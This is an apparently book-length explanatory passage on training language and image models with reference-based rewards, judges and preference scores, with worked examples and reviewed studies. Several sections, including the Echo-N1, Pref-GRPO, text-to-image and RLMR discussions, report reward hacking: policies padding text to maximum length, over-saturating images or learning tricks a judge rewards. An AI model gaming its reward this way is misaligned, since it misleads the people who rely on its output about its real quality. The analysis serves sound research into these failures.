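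The gains seem to be in qualities that good answers share. Chang and colleagues found that the BLEU model's answers were more factual than those of the other two methods on two of three datasets, and they trace BLEU's agreement with people largely to correct facts and proper formatting. Imitation did about as well when trained for as many steps, and on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B it did clearly better, scoring 37.7 against 33.8. So the gains may come more from the many good references than from the reward. The creative score is encouraging, but it measures whether a judge likes the writing, and a competent blend could score well.

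The experiment also suggests that training works better on prompts where the base model's answers are far from the references. With 1,000 training prompts, using those where the base model was furthest from the references raised the average to 45.3, while using those where it was already close gave an average of 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's.

A policy can also develop a habit that doesn't come from the references. The 7-billion-parameter model began very few of its answers with "Certainly!" before training and 27.1% after, though the word appears in under 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight bias from the model's original training. An editor who finds a new tic in her policy's stories should therefore check whether her loved stories have it before she calls it copying.

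Earlier attempts to train on word overlap often went badly. In machine translation, researchers who optimised BLEU found that training was unstable and output got worse. In summarisation, a team at Salesforce found in 2017 that a model trained on ROUGE alone got higher ROUGE scores than one that also learned by imitation, but people found its summaries much harder to read. Chang and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms. The base model probably matters a lot, because if it already writes fluent text, most of its samples are readable and BLEU is only needed to choose among readable answers.

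### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which allows a different kind of closeness. The reward can be the probability that the model gives to the reference after its own reasoning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. For a prompt x, the policy writes some reasoning z. The training program then puts the reference y* where the policy's answer would go and computes

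R = π(y* | x, z)

The reward R is the probability that the policy gives the reference answer after the reasoning z. It equals the average exact-match reward (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) over answers sampled after z, so the two rewards have the same optimum. But R is graded. Suppose one line of reasoning gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.01. If one answer were sampled after each, both would almost certainly be wrong and get an exact-match reward of 0, whereas R is ten times higher for the second line of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues prove that updates based on R are never noisier than those from exact matching.

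One part of VeriFree's update makes good reasoning more probable. The other raises the probability of the reference itself in proportion to R, so the policy does learn from the text of the reference, most strongly when its reasoning already led to that answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that this weighting is important. Two older methods raise the reference's probability equally whatever the reasoning, which could train a model to answer "6" after working out that there are 7 apples.

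R is a product of the probabilities of the reference's tokens, which makes it touchy. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of a three-token reference with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product grows fivefold, though the cause may be no more than a choice between synonyms. They therefore use the average,

r = (1/|y*|) · Σᵢ pᵢ

where |y*| is the number of tokens in the reference and pᵢ the probability of the i-th. In the example it goes from 0.54 to 0.55. The average is more forgiving, sometimes too forgiving. If a long answer turns on the word "not", getting that one word wrong costs very little.

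To reward only what the reasoning adds, RLPR also subtracts r′, the same average when the model gives the reference without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. Since r′ is the same for every rollout on a prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean anyway, the subtraction changes the advantages only through the cut-off at zero, which gives zero reward to all reasoning that made the reference less likely.

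Both methods work well on questions with short, definite answers. Zhou and colleagues used about 61,000 questions from many fields, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. Their largest model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 65.9% when a separate model checked the answers. It trained for about 3,000 steps of 16 questions each, less than one pass through the data, so it had almost no chance to memorise references. Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 prompts, none of them mathematical. Its average on four general benchmarks rose from 44.9% to 56.1%, and its score on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 37.6% to 56.5%. VeriFree also improved mathematics in a run without mathematical examples, so in both cases reasoning skill evidently carried over to a subject that the references didn't cover.

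These rewards are much less promising for creative writing. Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata have applied one of this family to long-form stories. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tested two variants as baselines for its own method, one using the logarithm of the reference's probability and the other using perplexity, a related measure. It reports the better variant for each task. GPT-5 rated the models' poems from 0 to 100. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward raised the average rating from 54.0 to 55.4, while fine-tuning on expert poems raised it to 65.4. In mathematics, the reward raised accuracy from 44.2% to 49.3%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 42.3%.

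A likely reason is that in mathematics the reasoning determines the answer, whereas even an excellent plan for a poem leaves nearly every word undecided. Most of a poem's probability depends on word choices that no reasoning could predict, so the reward depends little on whether the plan was good. A model that planned a better poem than the expert's could even lose reward, because its plan would make the expert's words less likely. The test isn't conclusive, though, because Cai and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Zhou and colleagues also note that earlier methods with logarithmic rewards did worse than ordinary checking of answers, and the poetry test didn't include VeriFree's plain probability or RLPR's average.

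The reward also depends on the base model sometimes finding useful reasoning. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 2.0% to 2.2% with this reward, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues suspect that its reasoning was too poor for the probabilities to be informative.

### Measuring progress along a reference

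A reference can also show how far an attempt has got. In robot training, for example, a video of a successful attempt shows each stage of the task in order. But if the reward is raw similarity to the video, a robot could collect it at every step by holding still in a pose that looks like one of the frames.

In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by rewarding progress. They cut one successful demonstration into short overlapping clips and give each a progress value between 0 and 1 according to its place in the video. During training, a comparison model finds the clip that best matches the robot's last few frames. The reward is 1 if the match is good enough and the clip's progress value is higher than any the attempt has reached so far, and 0 otherwise. Standing still or repeating a stage earns nothing. The robot can move at its own speed, pause, or recover from a mistake. Skipping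 stages reduces its total reward, because a jump from an early stage to a late one earns one point, while passing through ten stages earns ten. The reward still favours the demonstrated route, but not its exact timing or appearance.

The comparison model learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, so it needs no robot data. The program decides what counts as a good match by comparing the demonstration with itself. It records each clip's best score and accepts a match within 0.5 of that score. Without this check, a failed attempt that looks nearly right can receive too much reward. In one pair of shirt-folding attempts, the failed one received half as much reward as the successful one. Without the check it received about 1.9 times as much.

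On nine simulated tasks, Yang and colleagues found that rewarding progress worked better than rewarding raw similarity from the same comparison model. They show that result only as learning curves, but give success rates for TemporalOT, a reward that aligns the whole attempt with the demonstration. On long household tasks, robots succeeded 95.6% of the time with RARM and 22.6% with TemporalOT. When the experimenters knocked the arm 20 centimetres off course midway, the rates were 48.2% and 14.1%. A real robot folded a shirt successfully in 2 of 30 tests before training. After 90 practice attempts, it succeeded in 25 of 30 with RARM and in 7 of 30 with a reward only for a finished fold.

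The demonstration didn't have to look like the robot's own task. In one simulated task, training went about as well when the video showed an object of a different shape and colour, or when the whole demonstration came from a video generator. The order of the stages carried over, but relying on that order also limits the method. It has trouble with tasks that repeat the same motion, because the same view belongs to several stages, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to cover strategies that differ from the demonstrated one.

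An editor would find this idea hard to apply to stories. In the simulations, the robot also received a reward of 5 for completing the task, so closeness to the demonstration only guided it toward a goal that the program could check. Stories have stages too, but a policy that passes through all the stages of Marta's story repeats the template, and no program can check whether the result is good.

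## Rewards for doing better than rated examples

Stories the editor loved can also be used as a standard to beat. A judge model compares each lighthouse story the policy writes with the editor's examples, one at a time, and picks the better story in each pair. The reward is the share of these comparisons that the new story wins. A copy of Marta's story can only tie with the original, so the policy has to write a better story to win that comparison.

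### What a win rate rewards

With m references, the reward is

W(y) = (1/m) · Σⱼ P(y beats y*ⱼ)

where y is the rollout, y*ⱼ is the j-th reference and P is the probability that the judge picks y. The highest reward goes to an output that the judge prefers to every reference, and such an output doesn't have to resemble any of them.

Copying can still get a high reward. If the judge ranks stories consistently, a copy of the best of a hundred loved stories beats the other 99 and ties with the story it copies, for a win rate of 99.5%. A story better than all of them scores only half a percentage point higher. But a new story as good as the copy gets the same reward, whereas a reward for similarity would favour the copy. When two outputs have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the base model's odds between them. So if the base model was 10,000 times more likely to write the new story than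 the copy, the optimal policy is too, at any β.

The choice of references may matter less than one would expect. Suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so they depend only on the difference between the two stories' scores. The table shows how four new stories would do against a weak pool, where every story scores 0, and a strong pool, where every story scores 4.

| Judge's score for the new story | Win rate against the weak pool | Win rate against the strong pool |
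|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

Both pools put the four stories in the same order, as any other pool would, because a higher score improves a story's chances against every rival. The choice of pool changes only the gaps between their rewards. The weak pool rewards improvement from poor to decent the most, and improvement from good to excellent almost not at all. The strong pool does the reverse, so a policy that starts out poor learns very little from it.

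If the judge scores stories on a single scale of its own, replacing the stories an editor loved with tax guides would change how quickly the policy learns, but the policy would still move toward whatever the judge scores highly. The editor has to convey her taste to the judge in another way, such as by training it on her ratings or telling it what she values. She could also ask it which story is closer in style to her examples, but that would again reward resemblance, so a copy would earn the highest reward.

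Real judges may not apply the same scale in every comparison. A judge may mark a story down for melodrama only when the reference story has a very quiet ending, in which case the choice of references affects what wins. Only an experiment can show how large that effect is.

### The watercolour experiment

In August 2026 Surya Narreddi, who comes from art and design, posted a video of watercolours painted by a language model. The video drew more than 1.5 million views. He explained how he had trained an earlier version, which painted only close-up flowers, but hadn't released any code or models. Hugging Face rebuilt that version from his explanation and published all of it, including every painting and its reward. HuggingEnvs, a collection of open training environments, hosts the results.

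The policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gets the same request for a peach hibiscus in every training step. It writes a JavaScript program that paints with p5.brush, a library that simulates pigment bleeding past the edges of a shape. The prompt allows only ten of the library's 47 functions, which restricts the policy to filled shapes and preserves the watercolour look. A browser runs the program to produce the painting. The policy never sees any painting, and its only feedback is the reward.

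Four open-weight language models produced all 178 rated examples. Each worked from a real photograph of a hibiscus, wrote programs for the same library, and revised them over three rounds of written comments from a vision model. The Hugging Face article's author then rated the final paintings one at a time, kept 178, and sorted them into "love" and "okay".

At each training step, the program draws four references, two from each tier. The judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, is a general vision model not trained on the author's ratings. Its instructions are to weigh bleeds, translucent washes and soft edges. It compares each new painting with each reference twice, once in each order, so every painting has eight chances to win. A judge that always chose the first picture would give every painting four wins, so the policy would learn nothing from the comparisons but wouldn't be pushed in a wrong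 direction.

The full reward, with the weights that Narreddi had settled on, is

R = 0.05 · gate + 0.05 · length + 0.60 · wins + 0.30 · preference

The gate checks that the program runs, puts paint on the canvas and contains no attempt to trick the judge, such as writing text in the picture. The length term slightly favours longer programs. "Wins" is the share of the eight comparisons that the painting wins. "Preference" comes from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on 1.17 million human comparisons to predict how much people in general would like an image.

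Suppose a painting gets full marks for gate and length, wins six of its eight comparisons and has a preference score of 0.7. Its reward is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.21 = 0.76. One more win would add 0.075, as much as raising the preference score from 0.7 to 0.95.

All eight rollouts in a step are scored against the same four references, which protects training from chance differences in how hard the references are. In one run, the paintings from step 12 scored half a point less than those from step 11, though they looked about as good, mostly because step 12 had drawn the hardest references of the run. GRPO compares rollouts only within a step, so the hard references lowered all eight rewards together and did little harm. If each rollout had its own references, a poor painting with easy references could have scored higher than a good painting with hard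 ones.

### Three mixes of the reward

Hugging Face trained one model with Narreddi's weights (the judge-led run), one with the two large weights swapped (HPS-led) and one without the judge (HPS-only). The arrows in the table show the change from the average over the first third of training to the average over the last third. The bottom row shows the number of rollouts instead.

| | Judge-led | HPS-led | HPS-only |
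|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on wins | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Weight on preference | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Training steps | 110 | 110 | 60 |
| Total reward | 0.45 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.71 |
| Share of comparisons won | 0.36 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.83 | – |
| Preference score | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.82 | 0.57 → 0.71 |
| Share of canvas painted | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.30 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Rollouts with a reward below 0.3 | 99 → 16 | 37 → 4 | 33 → 11 |

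The total rewards cannot be compared between columns because each run used a different formula. The share of comparisons won is easier to interpret. Before training, the base model won 31.7% of its comparisons in Hugging Face's test for the judge-led run and 28.5% in the test that HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-led* reports. Each test used 40 paintings. By the last third of training, the two policies were winning 70% and 83% of their comparisons, respectively.

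Half of those comparisons were against "okay" paintings. Even if the policies won all of these, they must have won at least 40% of their comparisons with loved paintings in the judge-led run and at least 66% in the HPS-led run. So by then the judge rated the HPS-led policy's paintings above the typical painting that the author loved.

Much of the progress in all three runs came from avoiding failures such as nearly blank canvases and shapeless washes. Little else improved in the HPS-only run, where the median painting's reward rose by 0.155 but the reward of the best painting in each step rose by only 0.034. Hugging Face attributes three quarters of the rise in the average to bad paintings becoming rare, and the share is above 90% in the breakdown in HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-only*. In the runs with a judge, the good paintings improved too. Their improvement added 0.12 to the average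 reward in the judge-led run and 0.16 in the HPS-led run, compared with 0.03 in the HPS-only run.

According to Hugging Face, HPSv3 gave little further reward once a painting showed petals around a centre and a stem, whereas even a good painting can score higher by beating a rival that is still unbeaten. This is plausible and fits the theory, because a win rate against strong rivals keeps rising as the best outputs improve. But the HPS-only run was also much shorter. Its reward was rising faster in the last 15 steps than over the whole run, and HuggingEnvs projects that it would not have run out of bad paintings until around step 94. The good paintings might have started to improve after that. A fairer comparison would run each of the three mixes several times, for the same number of steps.

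In the judge-led run, a presentable painting with a preference score of 0.6 that loses all eight comparisons earns 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28 and counts as very bad. The same painting would earn 0.64 in the HPS-only run. Part of the drop from 99 to 16 in very bad paintings therefore comes from decent paintings that began to win comparisons occasionally.

The HPS-led policy finished ahead on wins as well as on preference, even though the judge-led run put more weight on winning. With only one run per mix, this could be chance, or noise in the judge might explain it. HuggingEnvs calls the judge the noisiest part of the reward, and the judge-led run barely changed for its first thirty steps. A steadier preference score may have helped the HPS-led policy make better paintings sooner, which then won more comparisons. If so, the judge and HPSv3 mostly rewarded the same improvements, which made the experiment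 an easy test. A taste that conflicts with what most people like would be harder to learn.

### What the ratings could teach

Hugging Face concludes that the hand-rated pool can steer the policy, but the design of the reward gives a strong reason to doubt that the ratings did. According to Hugging Face, two references come from each tier, and a win earns the same reward against either tier. If the author had swapped the "love" and "okay" labels, the program would still draw two paintings from each group, the judge would make the same choices, and every reward would stay the same. The policy therefore can't learn from this reward which group the author preferred.

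The policies also didn't follow the prompt's instruction to paint fifteen to thirty filled shapes. They painted between seven and nine on average, because the number of shapes had almost no relation to the reward. A preference in the prompt or in the pool's labels affects the policy only if it affects the reward.

The author's taste could still have entered through the selection of the 178 paintings and the written description of what the judge should weigh. The description probably mattered more, because if the judge has one scale, the selection only sets how hard the references are to beat. Hugging Face writes that "better" in this experiment means closer to the pool, but no painting can be more like a reference than the reference itself. For a new painting to win, the judge must have found more of some quality in it, such as softer edges or more convincing bleeds.

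Narreddi's original compared new paintings only with the top tier. The labels do have an effect there, because they decide which paintings the policy has to beat. But the judge still isn't told what made those paintings special, so the labels mainly raise the standard that new paintings have to meet.

Hugging Face added the okay tier so that a weak policy could win some comparisons early in training, and the win rates for the weak and strong pools show why this helps. Later, the policy learns less and less from the easy rivals. One of the project's untried ideas is to gradually draw more of the rivals from the loved paintings until no others are used, which would keep the rivals close to the policy's level.

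A model could learn the author's taste from the labels only if the reward treated the two tiers differently. The judge could see paintings labelled "loved" and "okay" and decide which group a new painting belongs with. This would bring back some reward for resemblance, though less than a reward based on the loved paintings alone.

An easier check is to have the judge compare the loved paintings with the okay ones. If it picks the loved painting about half the time, its choices are unrelated to the author's taste. If it picks the loved one nine times out of ten, a win over the pool is decent evidence of what the author likes, even though the reward never used the labels. Hugging Face doesn't report this check, and hasn't tested whether the judge gives the same picture the same verdict twice.

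Untested judges may be unreliable. *EditScore*, a study of rewards for image editing, found that even the largest open vision-language models gave no effective learning signal. The watercolour judge gave some signal, since the win rates rose, but that only shows that the policy learned to produce what the judge rewards.

Using a different pool would show more directly what the pool contributes. Hugging Face tried this while looking for the cause of some early failures, but the attempt doesn't show what the pool contributes because the reward stayed flat in every run at that stage, whichever reward was used. The learning rate was too low and most of the model's layers were not being trained. With the working settings, the project could repeat the judge-led run against 178 random paintings that nobody had selected, and ask the author to rate the results of both runs without knowing which was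 which.

In both runs with a judge, the painted share of the canvas more than doubled. That could reflect the author's taste, or the judge may simply give higher scores for a surface feature, the amount of paint. If the loved paintings in the published pool have no more paint on them than the okay ones, the preference for more paint came from the judge.

### Whether the policy copied the pool

The paintings within each run came to look alike, and Hugging Face describes the typical ones as "takes of the same flower". It attributes this to the pool, which contains only one subject, and argues that rewarding a model for matching one flower will teach it to paint that flower.

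The comparison between runs suggests that the paintings can become alike without a pool to copy. The HPS-only run had no references in its reward, yet to the author's eye it converged the most, with most of its paintings settling on the same colours in only 60 steps. The best HPS-led paintings shared a soft, wet look. The judge-led run, which depended most on the pool, ended up the most varied and, in the author's view, the most interesting artistically. Using a single prompt and maximising reward, which favours a few high-scoring outputs, is enough to explain the similarity.

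It is less clear why the judge-led run stayed more varied. The references changed at every step, so perhaps no single look won every time. Or noise from the judge may have slowed training, so that the policy learned less and kept more of the base model's variety. The verdict also rests on the impression of one person, who built the experiment, from one run per mix.

The policy would struggle to copy a particular painting from the pool, because it never sees the paintings and gets no extra reward for closely matching one. It could more easily acquire the pool's general look, and may have shared some of that look from the start. The pool and the policy use the same library, and two of the four models that made the pool belong to the same Qwen family as the policy. Those two models made 57 of the pool's 178 paintings.

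Nobody has reported how close the policy's paintings come to their nearest neighbours in the pool. The data for this are public, including the program behind each painting, so anyone could compare both the pictures and the code. The comparison should include the base model's paintings, in case any resemblance was there before training.

Hugging Face reports no results on a subject held out from training. The project tested the model again after the HPS-only run, but a loading error caused the test to measure the base model instead, so HuggingEnvs withheld the numbers. A corrected test of generalisation is still pending. Alex Yango has used the same method with a different pool to paint animals, which shows that the method can be repeated for other subjects, but not that a trained model transfers to them.

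### A reference answer as a brake on reward hacking

Comparing each reply with a reference reply can also make a flawed reward model harder to exploit. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot with 32 billion parameters to be an emotional companion. Judging empathy is a matter of taste, since a reply that comforts one person can seem intrusive to another. For these conversations, the reward is 1 if a judge finds the chatbot's reply more empathetic than a fixed reference reply, and 0 otherwise.

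Zhang and colleagues chose references that the policy could sometimes beat, much as Hugging Face did. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies of varying quality and graded them from 1 to 5, and the replies graded 3 became the references. Before training, they also removed conversations in which the policy already beat the reference reliably. Otherwise, every reply in many groups would have won, and the policy would have learned nothing from those groups.

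To test whether the reference itself helps, they used a different reward model, WorldPM, which gives each reply a single score. After further training on their own preference data, WorldPM scored the better reply higher in 98% of held-out pairs. But it failed almost at once when used as a reward. The better replies in its training data were usually longer, and the policy soon learned to write replies up to the maximum length, regardless of their content.

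This reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples when WorldPM scored each reply on its own. It began after about 4,000 when the reward was instead WorldPM's estimated probability that the reply would beat a high-rated reference, and the reward rose more smoothly until then.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reference makes superficial tricks less useful, because the policy has to produce something better than a solid baseline. But a judge that mistakes length for quality will also prefer a padded reply to the baseline. If WorldPM's probability follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the reference doesn't change the order of the replies at all, and the most padded one still comes first. Only the size of the gains changes. Suppose each round of padding adds 2 to a reply's score, from 0 to 2, 4 and 6. Scored alone, every round earns another 2 points. Against a reference with a score of 0, the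 probability of winning goes from 50% to 88%, 98% and almost 100%, so the first round pays well and the third pays next to nothing. The hack becomes less profitable but remains optimal, which fits a delay. (Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would enlarge those small gains again.)

A win-or-lose reward discourages padding further, because once a reply beats the reference, more padding can't raise its reward. Zhang and colleagues found that hacking began later with this reward than with the probability. But the policy also gets no extra reward for a reply that is far better than the reference. Once it wins every time, it stops learning from that conversation until someone supplies a stronger reference.

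The final chatbot was trained with a judge that Zhang and colleagues had taught to reason in writing before choosing between two replies. The chatbot's reward rose steadily, without the sudden jump in length. This improvement can't all be attributed to the reference, because the judge was also a different kind of model and training included a second reward for sounding human. On held-out pairs, the judge was right 93.3% of the time on a stricter test that required it to choose correctly with the replies in both orders. WorldPM had looked at least as good on held-out pairs, so accuracy on existing replies didn't predict which of the two would stay reliable once a policy was trained to raise its score.

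The trained chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, compared with none for Qwen3-32B, the model it started from. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the references and scored those conversations, so the chatbot may have improved partly by learning to produce what Gemini scores highly.

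## General preference scores that ask for nothing in particular

An editor who doesn't want to build a reward from her own ratings can download a reward model trained on many other people's choices, or ask an untrained judge to mark each story out of ten. Either way, each story gets one number for "quality", which doesn't depend on the stories she loved or her reasons for loving them. The policy can't learn to copy Marta's story from such a score, but it may not learn much of the editor's taste either.

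### Averaging away disagreement

Suppose two raters mark three versions of a story out of ten. One version is bold, one is plain, and one is in between.

| Version | Rater A | Rater B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Plain | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

The medium version has the highest average, though neither rater likes it best. A policy trained on the average moves toward stories that both raters would give a 6, even though it could have written each of them a story they would give a 10. If a third rater with A's taste joins, the averages become 7, 6 and 4, with the bold version highest, and the policy moves toward stories that B would give a 1. What the policy learns therefore depends on which raters the developer happened to recruit.

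If A and B only say which version they prefer, every pair of versions gets one vote each way. A reward model fitted to those votes with the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three versions the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the votes.

Averaging ratings helps when raters disagree because one of them made a mistake, for instance from tiredness, since mistakes partly cancel out. But averaging everything into a single score also treats differences in taste as mistakes.

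Developers may remove much of the disagreement before training. For HPSv3, the image preference model used in the watercolour project, Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people compare each newly collected pair of images. Annotators qualified by agreeing with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Ma and colleagues then kept only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the preferred image. A pair that offered a choice between a bold image and a plain one would probably have been removed. HPSv3 still scores such images, but it has to extrapolate from pairs on which people agreed.

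The filter did not cover all the training data. According to the supplement by Ma and colleagues, the final mix had about 1.5 million pairs, of which 652,000 came from this new collection. The rest came from older datasets and from choices made by users of Midjourney, an image generator, so the data probably still included some differences in taste. The annotators were also mostly young, with 89% aged 18 to 40.

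HPSv3 represents uncertainty by predicting a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score. But the bold and plain versions would both get a mean of 5.5 and a wide spread, so the policy couldn't learn from those two numbers which version to write for whom.

### When every output scores alike

A general score may easily separate good outputs from bad ones but still be poor at ranking several decent ones. This matters more as training goes on, because the policy's outputs become better and more alike. *HPSv3++*, a follow-up to HPSv3, measured the standard deviation of scores within groups of images for the same prompt. During reinforcement learning, the standard deviation fell from 1.07 to 0.82 for HPSv3 but rose from 1.23 to 2.67 for the new model.

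A small spread is a problem because the score's errors don't shrink with it. Suppose each rollout's score is its real quality plus an error, both normally distributed, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. Early in training, real quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the higher-scoring of two rollouts is really better 97% of the time. Later, when the standard deviation of real quality is only 0.01, the higher-scoring rollout is really better 65% of the time. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the late advantages are as large as the early ones but consist mostly of error; otherwise, they are about nine times smaller.

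In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the inflated differences an "illusory advantage" and blame them for reward hacking in image generators. In their experiments, training on one general score led to over-saturated colours and training on another led to unnaturally dark images, while in both cases the score kept rising. A reward model that scores dark images slightly too high does so in every group, and dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges that bias each time, whereas random errors would mostly cancel over many steps.

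Wang and colleagues instead have a model compare the images in a group and reward each image for the share of the others it beats. They report an overall gain of 5.84% on their own benchmark and much less reward hacking. But win rates spread out even when the images are practically identical and the model is choosing at random. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which image in a group scores highest. A reward that favours dark images would therefore lead to dark images even without the division, only more slowly. Comparisons therefore help only if the model is better at comparing similar images than at scoring them one by one.

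The rise in spread from 1.23 to 2.67 for HPSv3++ is also weaker evidence than it looks. Tripling every score would triple the spread without improving any rankings. HPSv3++ is explicitly trained to produce a wide spread, and it receives the current stage of reinforcement learning as an input. When its developers changed only that input and kept the images the same, the spread still grew, for example from 1.24 to 1.60 on images from the generator SDXL. Some of the fall in spread for HPSv3 was also correct, because the images had become more alike.

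A user study gives better evidence for the new model. Its developers trained the image generator Qwen-Image once with each reward, and 12 people compared the results on 100 prompts. They preferred the images from the HPSv3++ run 77.5% of the time.

The training data may explain much of this. The new pairs used to train HPSv3 compare images from different generators, or generated images with photographs. HPSv3++ adds 212,000 pairs in which both images come from Qwen-Image, which is much closer to the comparison GRPO needs. After training on these pairs, and before any reward for a wide spread was added, the standard deviation on Qwen-Image groups rose from 2.79 to 5.63. It barely changed on images from an old generator already in HPSv3's training data. So HPSv3 probably saturated partly because it had never learned to tell apart images from the same good generator. This is another reason for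 an editor to rate her policy's own stories, ideally several for the same prompt.

### Features that raise the score everywhere

A shortcut is a feature, such as length, polish or saturated colour, that raises the score on almost any prompt without making the output better. Suppose a hundred extra words add 0.1 to a story's score whatever the story is about. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies a story's odds by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, for every hundred extra words. The policy also gets far more practice with the shortcut than with anything specific, because it can learn to write longer stories from any prompt but can learn what makes a ghost story frightening only from prompts for ghost stories.

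Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, including HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv3. The HPSv2 score and a separate aesthetic score rose, while the images matched their prompts less well and their colours became over-saturated. The measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000 planned steps.

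They also found that this reward hardly penalises visible artefacts, such as a duplicated limb or a bent tennis racket. They collected 202 pairs of images in which one image was clean and the other had an artefact. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in only 108 pairs, little better than chance, and the aesthetic score did so in 84, worse than chance. A policy trained on either score would therefore lose little reward by producing such artefacts.

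Asking a specific question worked better. Hong and colleagues asked an untrained vision model only whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and refined the wording of the question using about 200 example images. This judge preferred the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs, though the test suited a judge that looked only for artefacts. When they added it to HPSv2 as a second reward for the larger Janus-Pro model, the realism score rose from 0.47 to 0.66, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. A rubric extends this approach to a list of specific questions.

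Other general scores have rewarded different features. Ma and colleagues found that an open-source aesthetic model gave much higher scores to oil paintings. An image generator they trained on HPSv2 added decorative lights and objects that the prompts hadn't mentioned. They report less of this with HPSv3, but they developed HPSv3 themselves, and their evidence is a set of example images they chose.

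In writing, the usual shortcut is length. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B for creative writing with two rewards. One was a general writing score learned from 200,000 human comparisons, and the other checked whether a text met every constraint in its prompt, such as a word limit. The "win rate" column shows how often a judge preferred the model's text to the answer that human experts had chosen as the best of six from strong models.

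| Training | Writing quality | Win rate | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% |

Training on constraints alone made the writing worse, because a flat story that meets every constraint gets full marks from the constraint check. It improved instruction following on one test, but the score on a second test fell slightly, from 83.36% to 82.77%.

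When the policy was trained on the writing score alone, its texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and followed instructions less well. Liao and colleagues call this reward hacking, but both measures of writing also improved. (Their text gives the writing quality as 6.35, not 7.05, but that is still an improvement.) The policy may have learned both to exploit the score and to write somewhat better. However, language models judged the writing, so part of the gain could come from their bias towards long texts.

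The method that gives *RLMR* its name lowers the reward of texts that break a constraint just enough to put them below the group's average. The penalty is at least

δ = (n · r + n · γ − S) / (n − k)

where n is the number of texts in the group, k is the number that break a constraint, r is the highest score among those k, S is the sum of all the scores, and γ is the required distance below the average. Suppose three stories score 9, 8 and 2, the second is over the word limit, and γ is 1. Then δ = (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 9, 4 and 2, with an average of 5, so training makes the second story less likely even though it is well written. A fixed penalty of 1 would have left it above the average. The method can restrain length only when the prompt sets a limit, and it doesn't make the writing score any closer to an editor's taste.

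### How far a policy can follow an imperfect score

Researchers had measured the general pattern before these studies. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human raters, because human labels were too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score in training kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

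R = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and training beyond it makes the policy worse. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. In their setup, a KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier.

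Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. A correction for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length.

More recent work asks how much the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement in a simplified model:

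gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence allowed from the base policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Picking the best of N random answers uses a divergence of roughly log N, and the best of N normally distributed values is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, which explains the part with K. But the comparisons can only rank a limited number of answers, and searching among more than that brings no further gain. So a developer with few comparisons should also keep the policy closer to the base model.

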